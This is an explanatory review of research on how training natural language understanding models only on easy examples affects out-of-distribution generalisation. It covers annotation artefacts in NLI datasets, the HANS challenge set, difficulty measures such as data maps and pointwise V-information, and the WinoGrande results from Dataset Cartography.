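# Why training only on easy examples can hurt out-of-distribution generalisation in natural language understanding

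## Language understanding tasks, test sets and spurious features

Natural language understanding is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with what sentences mean, such as whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions ask the same thing. Researchers usually train a model for such a task on many thousands of labelled examples. Most of these are easy, meaning that the model gets them right early in training and with confidence. A model trained only on the easy examples tends to score worse on test examples collected elsewhere than a model trained on an equally large random or harder part of the same dataset. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) reported this pattern for a dataset of commonsense puzzles. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports a related failure in newer language models, where training on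 only the easier questions of a benchmark did not carry over to the harder ones. The leading explanation is that a model can often get an easy example right for the wrong reason.

### Fine-tuning and the tasks

Most of the experiments in this literature fine-tune a pretrained model. In pretraining, a model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns from a large body of unlabelled text to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, was pretrained without the second task. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller labelled dataset. For each example *x*, the model outputs a probability for each possible label, and gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to reduce −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the recorded label. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, and Swayamdipta and colleagues ran five or six.

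The most common task is natural language inference (NLI), in which the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators a worked example based on the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

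| Label | Hypothesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | This may be so, but the caption mentions no stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

Five datasets come up repeatedly:

- SNLI, the dataset of Bowman and colleagues, has about 570,000 premise–hypothesis pairs, nearly all with photo captions as premises.
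- MultiNLI (or MNLI), from Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, has 433,000 such pairs from ten genres of English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls.
- WinoGrande, which *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) puts at 44,000 examples, offers two candidates for a blank: if a man buys roses instead of carnations "because the ___ were more beautiful", which flowers belong there?
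- QNLI, a part of the benchmark collection *GLUE* (2018) with 105,000 training pairs, pairs a question with a sentence, and the model decides whether the sentence contains the answer.
- QQP, also in GLUE, has 364,000 training pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the model decides whether the two are duplicates.

### Core features, spurious features and annotation artefacts

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label in any dataset for the task. In the couch example, the core feature is that nobody can run and sit at once. A spurious feature correlates with the label in one dataset but does not determine it, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), makes much the same distinction between "robust" and "non-robust"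 features.

Negation is the best-known case. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in a hypothesis strongly indicate contradiction. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training data, all in examples labelled contradiction. The shortcut is to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation, without using the premise.

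A counterexample is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label (some papers call it a "minority" or "anti-biased" example). Counterexamples are scarce for negation. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a version of the MultiNLI training set with 206,175 examples and lists 1,521 entailments whose hypothesis has one of the four negation words, which is about 0.7% of the set.

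Negation still matters to meaning, and "Nobody is in the pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. Gururangan and colleagues point out that each example is correct even when the dataset has artefacts, but the sample is skewed towards certain kinds of contradiction and entailment. The link between the negation word and the label is spurious because it would weaken or vanish if people with other writing habits had written the pairs.

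The second documented case is more general, because it does not depend on naming the cue beforehand. If NLI examples required comparing two sentences, a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier of this kind, which represents a sentence by its words and two-word sequences. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where guessing the most common label gives about 34% and 35%. Román Jaimes ran the same test on SNLI with a small pretrained model, which scored 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% when also given the premise.

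A hypothesis-only score shows that the hypothesis contains cues to the label, but not that a model given both sentences relies on them. Román Jaimes argues that accuracy up to the hypothesis-only level probably comes from spurious correlations and not from inference, but a model that sees both sentences could reach the same answers by using the premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested this more directly by splitting the test pairs according to whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly. ESIM, a strong NLI model of the time that received both sentences, scored 92.6% on the SNLI pairs the classifier got right and 71.3% on the others. Reliance on artefacts would produce such a gap, though the remaining pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

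The patterns come mostly from the way people write when they are paid to write many sentences quickly. The workers who produced SNLI and MultiNLI were given a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues infer from the results that workers wrote true sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog") or by deleting words. For sentences that might be true, workers added a purpose or an adjective. For false ones, they added a negation or changed the activity, which is why "sleeping" is associated with contradiction. The word "cat" is also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

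The instructions may have made these artefacts worse. Their example about two dogs already contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and all three appear as artefacts in the finished dataset. Deleting words from the premise to write a hypothesis also left an artefact. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones, so word overlap is also a cue for entailment.

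If spurious features come from writers' habits, they should differ between groups of writers, and *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, partly supports this. The three words most strongly associated with contradiction were all negations in the pairs written by lay people, compared with only one of the top three in the pairs written by experts. Replacing people with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, higher than its 72% on SNLI.

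### Test sets that share the shortcut and test sets that do not

Researchers usually test a trained model on part of the dataset held back from training. Test examples drawn from the same collection as the training data form an in-distribution (ID) test set. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* that a random split puts the same shortcuts in the training and test sets, so a model that has learned little else can still do well. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set consists of examples collected independently of the training data, for the same task or a close one. In the statistical definition given in the survey by Du, He and colleagues, inputs *X* and labels *Y* follow the same joint distribution in training and in an ID test, and a different one in an OOD test.

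The two ways of drawing the line sometimes classify the same test set differently. MultiNLI comes with a "mismatched" test set from five genres that are absent from its training data, so the distribution of texts differs, but the same project collected the pairs by the same procedure. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM trained on MultiNLI scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. The same trained model scored only 60.7% on SNLI, where ESIM trained on SNLI reached 86.7%. A difference in what the labels mean is unlikely to explain this gap, since *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that annotators for the two datasets worked from very similar instructions.

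Some papers describe OOD results as generalisation to "other tasks", which in this literature mostly means other datasets for the same or a closely related task. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested their WinoGrande models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older collection of similar puzzles, and their SNLI and MultiNLI models on a set of handcrafted NLI pairs. For QNLI, they used question-answering passages with distracting sentences added. None of these experiments tested whether a model fine-tuned on NLI could summarise an article or hold a conversation.

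Even within one task, a single OOD score can be misleading. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. The largest OPT model trained on SNLI scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MultiNLI, but 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. There were two possible answers, so chance was 50%. After controlling for ID accuracy, they found that accuracy on one OOD test set correlated positively with accuracy on another in some models and negatively in others.

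Models score so low on HANS and PAWS because these are challenge sets, OOD test sets built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. HANS is the standard one for NLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, start from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Swapping the two nouns in the premise removes the entailment, although the words are exactly the same. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis gets the original pair right and the altered pair wrong. HANS targets that rule and two narrower ones.

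| Shortcut: the premise entails ... | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) |
|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken sequence of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, so the informative figure is accuracy on the half without entailment. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly perfect on the entailed half but scored below 10% on the other half in most cases. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test but 0% on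 pairs that differ only in having the subject and object swapped.

The MultiNLI training data offer a plainer explanation for the models' errors on HANS than the difficulty of its sentences. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise alone, so a model could fit them with a second shortcut and still use the word-overlap rule. HANS is harder for humans too, since people recruited online averaged 76% on a sample of it, well below what the same population scores on MultiNLI. But they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while the models' errors were almost all on the non-entailed ones.

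In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT trained in the ordinary way still fails like this, scoring 52.4% overall on HANS and 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed pairs for the three rules, in the order of the table. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of large language models rarely report NLI scores any more. It also reports that the larger Llama and Mistral models, given a few worked examples in the prompt, far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT on an NLI test designed to fool models. Most of what researchers know about easy and hard training examples, however, comes from smaller, fine-tuned models.

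### Three claims about easy-only training

The statement that easy examples hurt OOD generalisation leaves out what they are worse than. It can mean any of the following:

- Training on easy examples alone gives lower OOD accuracy than training on a random subset of the same size.
- It gives lower OOD accuracy than training on the full dataset.
- It gives lower OOD accuracy than training on a harder subset of the same size.

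Comparing easy examples with a random subset of the same size is the cleanest test of whether easy examples make poor training material on their own, because only the mix of examples changes. The mix may not differ much, since Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the large majority of examples in the datasets they mapped were easy. A random subset is therefore mostly easy too, and any gap in accuracy must come from the minority of other examples in it. Comparing easy examples with the full dataset changes both the mix and the amount of data, and a model may lose accuracy when trained on any third of the data. Someone deciding whether to discard data still needs this second comparison.

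Comparing an easy subset with a harder one gives weaker evidence that easy data are at fault than comparing it with a random subset or the full dataset. If the hard examples were unusually good, the easy subset would do worse than the harder one even if it were as good as a random draw. The WinoGrande experiment in *Dataset Cartography* allows all three comparisons. Training on the easiest third of the data, the examples with the highest confidence, gave an OOD test score 1.7 points below training on a random third, 2.1 below the full dataset and 3.7 below the best of the harder thirds. For SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI, the paper reports results for harder, random and full training sets but not for easy-only ones. Those results are evidence that hard examples help, but they don't show how a model trained only on easy examples would have done.

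## How training examples are sorted into easy and hard

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of WinoGrande, using an earlier training run of the same kind of model to decide which examples were easy. Other researchers count how often a model forgets an example, check whether half of the input is enough to answer it, or count how many different models answer it correctly. These measures overlap, but an example can be easy by one and hard by another, so a finding about easy data may hold for only one measure.

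### The data map

Swayamdipta and colleagues sort examples by training dynamics, meaning how a model's predictions on each training example change over the epochs of training. They fine-tune a model once on the whole training set. At the end of each epoch *e*, they note the probability *pₑ* that the model gives to the example's recorded label. After *E* epochs, they reduce these probabilities to three numbers per example:

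- Confidence is the mean: *μ* = (1/*E*) Σ *pₑ*.
- Variability is the standard deviation: *σ* = √[(1/*E*) Σ (*pₑ* − *μ*)²].
- Correctness is the share of epochs in which the recorded label has the highest probability of all the labels.

Three invented examples over five epochs show how the numbers behave.

| Probability of the recorded label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
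|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 5/5 | Easy-to-learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 3/5 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0/5 | Hard-to-learn |

For the ambiguous example, the five probabilities differ from their mean by −0.36, 0.24, −0.26, 0.34 and 0.04. The squares of these differences average 0.074, and the square root of that is 0.27. The correctness figures hold for tasks with two or three labels, where a probability of 0.3 can't be the highest and 0.6 must be.

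All three numbers refer to the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. If the task has two labels, the model in the bottom row gives the other label a probability of at least 0.90 every time, so it is nearly certain of an answer that the dataset marks as wrong. Not all later papers define confidence this way. *SOI Matters* (Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the average of the model's highest predicted probability. By that definition, the bottom row would have a confidence of 0.93 and look like an easy example.

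The data map plots all the examples, with variability (*σ*) on the horizontal axis and confidence (*μ*) on the vertical axis. Easy-to-learn examples lie at the top left, hard-to-learn examples at the bottom left and ambiguous ones on the right. The points bulge to the right at middling confidence, partly because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which means that *σ*² cannot exceed *μ*(1 − *μ*). An example with a confidence of 0.96 can therefore have a variability of at most 0.20, while one with a confidence of 0.5 can reach 0.5.

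The regions have no fixed borders. To build a training subset, Swayamdipta and colleagues rank all the examples on one measure and take the top third. The third with the lowest variability mixes easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn examples, since both kinds have low variability. The third with the highest confidence contains only easy-to-learn examples, but it leaves many of them out, because the easy region holds well over a third of the data.

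Most examples count as easy partly because of the model and the measurement procedure. RoBERTa-large is pretrained and reaches 92% accuracy on the SNLI test set, so it gets most examples right. It also learns many of them before their probabilities are first measured, at the end of the first epoch, after about 5,700 updates (549,368 examples in batches of 96). An example that the model learned halfway through that epoch can therefore look the same as one it could solve after a few updates.

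The datasets are also repetitive. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) found that BERT extracted as much information about the labels, on average, when fine-tuned on 80% of SNLI as when fine-tuned on all of it. When many examples share a pattern, whether core or spurious, a model that learns it from some of them also gets the others right.

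In one easy-to-learn SNLI pair, the premise describes a girl examining a rock with excavating tools, and the hypothesis describes two men drafting a speech. In an ambiguous pair, the premise describes a woman in a blue apron, and the hypothesis puts her in a red dress. The dataset labels this pair neutral. In a hard-to-learn pair, the premise describes pedestrians walking down a street, and the hypothesis is that they are outside, but the dataset mislabels the pair as a contradiction.

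An example's place on the map depends partly on the model used to make it. When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced RoBERTa-large with BERT-large, the WinoGrande map kept its overall shape, but individual examples could move between regions. Weaker models, such as one based only on which words occur, spread the SNLI examples more widely and gave less distinct regions. Scores also vary somewhat between runs of the same model. Across five random seeds on WinoGrande, the average correlation between runs was at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. That is high enough to compare large groups of examples, but the position of a single example is less certain.

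### Forgetting events

An older measure uses only whether each prediction was right or wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) say a forgetting event occurs when a model classifies a training example correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. They call an example unforgettable if the model learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. They treat an example the model never learns as forgotten infinitely often, which puts it at the hard end of the ranking.

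In tests on images, the share of examples that were unforgettable in all five runs was 91.7% for the handwritten digits in MNIST and 31.3% for the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10.

Unlike confidence, forgetting events don't reflect how long the model took to learn an example. Vassef and colleagues recorded each example's results over ten epochs as a string of ones (right) and zeros (wrong). They then checked where each type of string fell on the data map of a Persian dataset for classifying users' requests.

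| Results over ten epochs | Correctness | Forgetting events | Where such examples mostly fell on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111111111 | 10/10 | 0 | Easy-to-learn |
| 0011111111 | 8/10 | 0 | From ambiguous to easy-to-learn |
| 0000000011 | 2/10 | 0 | Hard-to-learn and ambiguous |
| 0100010100 | 3/10 | 3 | All three regions, more often ambiguous |
| 0000000000 | 0/10 | Infinite, by convention | Hard-to-learn |

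An example that the model first gets right in the ninth epoch and never gets wrong afterwards has no forgetting events, so it is unforgettable under Toneva and colleagues' definition. The same example lies outside the easy-to-learn region of the data map. A subset of "unforgettable" examples can therefore include some that were hard to learn, especially when training stops soon after the model learns them.

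### Models that see part of the input

A partial-input model receives only part of each example. Gururangan and colleagues used a classifier that receives the hypothesis but not the premise. They call the premise-hypothesis pairs it classified correctly easy and the rest hard, regardless of how quickly a full model learns them.

*HypoNLI* (2020) instead sorts pairs using word patterns in the hypothesis that strongly indicate one label. A pair is easy if its patterns agree with the recorded label and hard if they go against it. In one easy pair, the premise describes two cats playing on a bed, and the hypothesis is "The dogs are playing on the bed". The hypothesis contains two patterns that occur with contradiction about 83% of the time, including the word "bed" at the end of a sentence, and the recorded label is contradiction. In one hard pair, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing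 into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman with "no" chest hair. The word "no" occurs with contradiction 82.7% of the time, but the recorded label is entailment.

The hard pairs in *HypoNLI* are counterexamples to a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues' hard set also includes pairs with no strong cue in either direction that the classifier mislabelled by chance. Similarly, the classifier labelled some of their easy pairs correctly only by chance.

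Whether an example is sorted as easy or hard also depends on the data used to train the partial-input model. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses written by one language model did much better on hypotheses written by other language models than on those in SNLI.

### Usable information

Ethayarajh and colleagues measure how much the input helps a particular family of models, *V*, to predict the label. They call this *V*-usable information. If someone encrypted all the sentences in SNLI, the text would still contain the same information about the labels in the ordinary mathematical sense, but BERT could no longer use it.

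To measure it, they fine-tune the model twice. One copy, *g*′, receives the normal input *x*. The other copy, *g*, receives an empty string (written ∅) and can only learn how common each label is. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an example with label *y* is the difference between the two log-probabilities, in bits:

PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g*′\[*x*\](*y*) − log₂ *g*\[∅\](*y*)

Examples with a high PVI are easy. If a task has three equally common labels, *g* gives each a probability of 1/3. When *g*′ gives the recorded label a probability of 0.96, the PVI is 1.53 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. A probability of 0.56 gives a PVI of 0.75 bits, and 0.07 gives −2.25 bits. A negative PVI means that the recorded label got a lower probability from the model than it would have from the label frequencies alone. The average PVI over the whole distribution is the V-usable information of the dataset.

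PVI is calculated on examples held back from training, whereas the usual data map scores examples that the model has trained on and may have partly memorised. When Ethayarajh and colleagues drew a data map of held-out SNLI pairs with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, PVI closely followed confidence. Average PVI was highest for the most easy-to-learn tenth of pairs, lowest for the most hard-to-learn tenth and in between for the most ambiguous tenth. But PVI uses a single probability, so it can't distinguish an example whose probability stayed at 0.56 throughout training from one whose probability swung between 0.2 and 0.9.

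PVI is measured in bits, so it also allows comparisons between datasets. BERT's predictions began to go wrong at about 0.5 bits in SNLI, MultiNLI and CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Ranking examples by confidence within each dataset would not show this shared threshold.

### Item response theory

The measures so far mostly depend on one model or one type of model. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions from the answers of many test-takers. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, applied it to NLI and sentiment classification, with neural networks as the test-takers. They used the simplest version, in which each test-taker *j* has an ability *θⱼ*, each question *i* has a difficulty *bᵢ*, and the probability of a correct answer is

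*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θⱼ* − *bᵢ*))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and falls to 12% when it is two units lower. The fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best explain the table of right and wrong answers.

Estimating difficulty this way requires test-takers who differ in ability. Lalor and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on random portions of SNLI and corrupted some of the labels so that some networks would be much worse than others. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* instead used public leaderboard results for between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each of six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. It then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. Using only a random quarter of the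 models barely changed the ranking (rank correlations of 0.998 or more), and newer models not used to estimate difficulty also did worse on the harder bins.

More complex versions of IRT add parameters for guessing or for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* rejects these versions because they sometimes gave odd results. The four-parameter version placed questions that no model had answered correctly in the middle of the difficulty scale, because the formula could fit those failures without rating the questions as hard.

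A question is easy in this sense if many fully trained models answer it correctly. The data map instead measures how early and how consistently a single model fits an example during training.

### How far the model-based measures agree

Many of these scores are close to interchangeable for large groups of examples, at least on images. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared scores for CIFAR-10, including average loss, forgetting events and the epoch after which the network always classified an image correctly. They averaged most of the scores over 40 training runs. The rank correlations between scores were mostly high, and a single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation. Kwok and colleagues are unsure how the variability score of Swayamdipta and colleagues relates to that dimension.

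The difficulty scores of individual examples are much less stable. Kwok and colleagues split the dataset into an easier and a harder half using scores averaged over five runs, then repeated the split with five other runs. Depending on which score they used, 5% to 20% of the images moved to the other half. Many images also became easier or harder when the type of network changed, and the scores of eight images were usually enough to tell two network designs apart.

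For text, agreement between models seems to depend on the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four pretrained models and found correlations above 0.80 between their PVI scores on SNLI, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA. They attribute the lower correlations to CoLA containing less information that the models can use, which makes the scores noisier. The four models are also rather similar, so agreement between them shows only that an example is easy for that type of model, and they could all be relying on the same shortcut.

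### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Researchers have also sorted examples by how hard they should be for people. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, use six such measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. They also use one model-based measure, the probability of the right label averaged over models trained on increasing amounts of data. They warn that human and model-based difficulty may not correlate strongly.

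*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found little or no positive correlation between most of these human measures and its IRT scores. The table shows some of the highest and lowest correlations.

| Human measure | Benchmark | Rank correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH (competition problems) | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
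| Question length | BBH (assorted reasoning tasks) | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | −0.28 |

One of the hardest questions for the models came from third-grade science. It asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. One of the easiest was an eighth-grade question about how a dam can harm a river.

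These correlations probably understate how much people and models agree on which questions are hard. The MATH questions all came from the benchmark's top difficulty level, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken correlations. Length and grade level are also rough proxies for how hard people find a question, since they do not measure how many people would get it right.

Lalor and colleagues had better data for this comparison, because 1,000 people had answered each of their sampled SNLI questions. The rank correlation between human and machine difficulty was 0.41 for their simpler networks and 0.50 for a more complex type. Two halves of the human data correlated at 0.99, so noise in the human answers can't explain why the human-machine correlations were much lower. *RIDE* (2025) found a similarly strong correlation, −0.52, between human difficulty ratings and newer models' average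 accuracy on competition mathematics. People and models therefore partly agree about what is hard, but not closely enough for one set of difficulty ratings to replace the other.

Agreement between annotators is a different kind of human measure, and on SNLI it follows the models' scores more closely. In the part of SNLI labelled by several annotators, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that annotators mostly agreed on high-confidence pairs and often disagreed on low-confidence ones. Variability added little to confidence as a predictor of agreement. Ethayarajh and colleagues likewise found higher average PVI where more annotators agreed with the recorded label. This is probably because unclear or wrong labels cause problems for both people and models. But in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic short-answer marking, agreement between human markers did not reliably predict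 how well language models agreed with them.

Asking a language model how hard a question is does not solve the problem either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of the difficulty of exam questions agreed with each other but diverged from students' real difficulties, and were too low overall. Models may still encode difficulty internally. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that linear predictors using a model's internal activations matched human difficulty ratings of competition problems with a rank correlation of up to 0.88. Difficulty scores based on language models' own attempts reached at most 0.58, though on a different set of problems.

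### What a high score can mean

An example can get a high confidence score because its core feature is clear, because a spurious feature gives the right answer, or because its label is clean. Often all three are true. In the pair with the cats on the bed, dogs are not cats, the word "bed" is associated with contradiction, and the annotator chose the right label. The confidence score does not show how much each of these contributed.

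To separate the contributions of some input features, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on altered versions of SNLI and compared the average pointwise V-information (PVI), in bits, for each label.

| What BERT receives | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences with the words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| The hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
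| Only the words that occur in both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis alone gives BERT almost half as much usable information as the full pair, and nearly all of that must come from spurious features. The rows do not add up to the total because different parts of the input can carry the same information.

A wrong label can make an easy example hard. In one of the hardest SNLI test pairs for BERT, the premise describes a laughing woman and the hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing". The sentences clearly contradict each other, and "not" is a common sign of contradiction, but the pair is labelled entailment. Its PVI is −7.9 bits, so BERT gave that label a probability of roughly 0.1%. With the correct label, the pair would almost certainly count as easy.

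Combining two measures narrows down the reason for a high score. If a full model is confident about a pair that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, the full model must have used something beyond the cues the hypothesis-only model learned. That could be the core feature, but it could also be word overlap between the two sentences, which a hypothesis-only model can't detect.

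## What happens to models trained only on the easy part

Most of the direct evidence on easy-only training comes from two studies. Both compare a model trained on the easy part of a dataset with one trained on a random part of the same size. Both use what were then strong encoder models, which read a whole input and output a label instead of generating text. The studies define the easy part differently. Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the easiest third of WinoGrande and found slightly worse performance on an OOD test set. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, kept everything except the examples that looked like counterexamples, and their models failed almost completely on one challenge set.

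### Equal thirds of WinoGrande

Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the 40,399 training puzzles in WinoGrande using the data map and other measures. For each ranking, they fine-tuned a fresh RoBERTa-large on the top third, about 13,500 puzzles. They chose the learning rate separately for each subset and averaged the results over three random seeds. The ID test was the WinoGrande validation set (1,268 puzzles), and the OOD test was 424 puzzles from the Winograd Schema Challenge.

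| Training data | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of WinoGrande | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third with the highest correctness | 70.8 | 84.1 |
| Third with the lowest variability | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| Third chosen by forgetting events | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| Third with the lowest correctness | 78.2 | 86.3 |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9 | 87.2 |
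| Third with the highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the easiest third instead of a random third lowered the score by 3.9 points on the ID test and 1.7 on the OOD test. The subsets with the highest correctness and the lowest variability did about as badly, but these results add little independent support because the subsets must consist largely of the same easy puzzles.

A loss of 1.7 points is small, but cutting the training set to a random third lowered OOD accuracy by only 0.4 points. For this test, which third the model was trained on mattered more than whether it also had the rest of the data.

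The size of the test set is a bigger worry, because a gap of 1.7 points on 424 puzzles is about seven puzzles. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.4 and 0.5 points, so luck in training probably does not explain the gap. But variation across seeds doesn't measure luck in which puzzles the test contains. At an accuracy of about 85%, a test of this size gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points, as large as the gap. The comparison between the models is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both answered the same puzzles.

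The experiment also provides no evidence that easy-only training is especially harmful OOD, since performance fell more than twice as much ID. Some of that difference comes from the tests. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that the official WinoGrande test data had been filtered with AFLite, which removes examples that simple linear classifiers can predict, and that this made the ID test harder than the OOD one. Their training data was unfiltered and still contained such examples, so a model that had seen only easy puzzles was at a particular disadvantage on the ID test.

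The two losses look more alike when measured as relative increases in errors. The model trained on the easiest third made about 15% more errors than the control on the ID test (30.6% of puzzles versus 26.7%) and about 12% more on the OOD test (16.1% versus 14.4%). On this evidence, the easiest third of WinoGrande is worse training material than a random third for both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles.

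### The other datasets

Swayamdipta and colleagues' experiments on SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI don't include a training set made up of only the easiest third of the examples, and the appendix adds only SNLI validation scores for the training sets shown below. The out-of-distribution tests were NLI Diagnostics, which has 1,105 handcrafted pairs, and Adversarial SQuAD, whose passages contain distracting sentences.

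| Training dataset | OOD test | All data | Random third | Lowest-confidence third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

The choice of training data hardly affected in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On the main ID test for each dataset, accuracy differed by at most 1.1 points between the best and worst of the four training sets.

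The QNLI result is the most reliable of the three. Its scores are averages over three seeds, its OOD test has 5,324 items, and the ambiguous third beat the random third by 5.6 points. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the paper gives the best of three runs, so readers can't see how much the runs varied. The lowest-confidence third of MultiNLI beat the full dataset by 0.3 points, or about three sentence pairs.

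These results give indirect evidence about easy data. Adding the other two-thirds of the training set, most of which is easy, to the ambiguous third lowered OOD accuracy on all four datasets, by 1.6 points for WinoGrande, 1.7 for SNLI, 1.9 for MultiNLI and 2.2 for QNLI. A large amount of easy data can apparently reduce the benefit of the rest. However, the added data also includes hard-to-learn examples, some with wrong labels, so the easy examples may not account for the whole drop.

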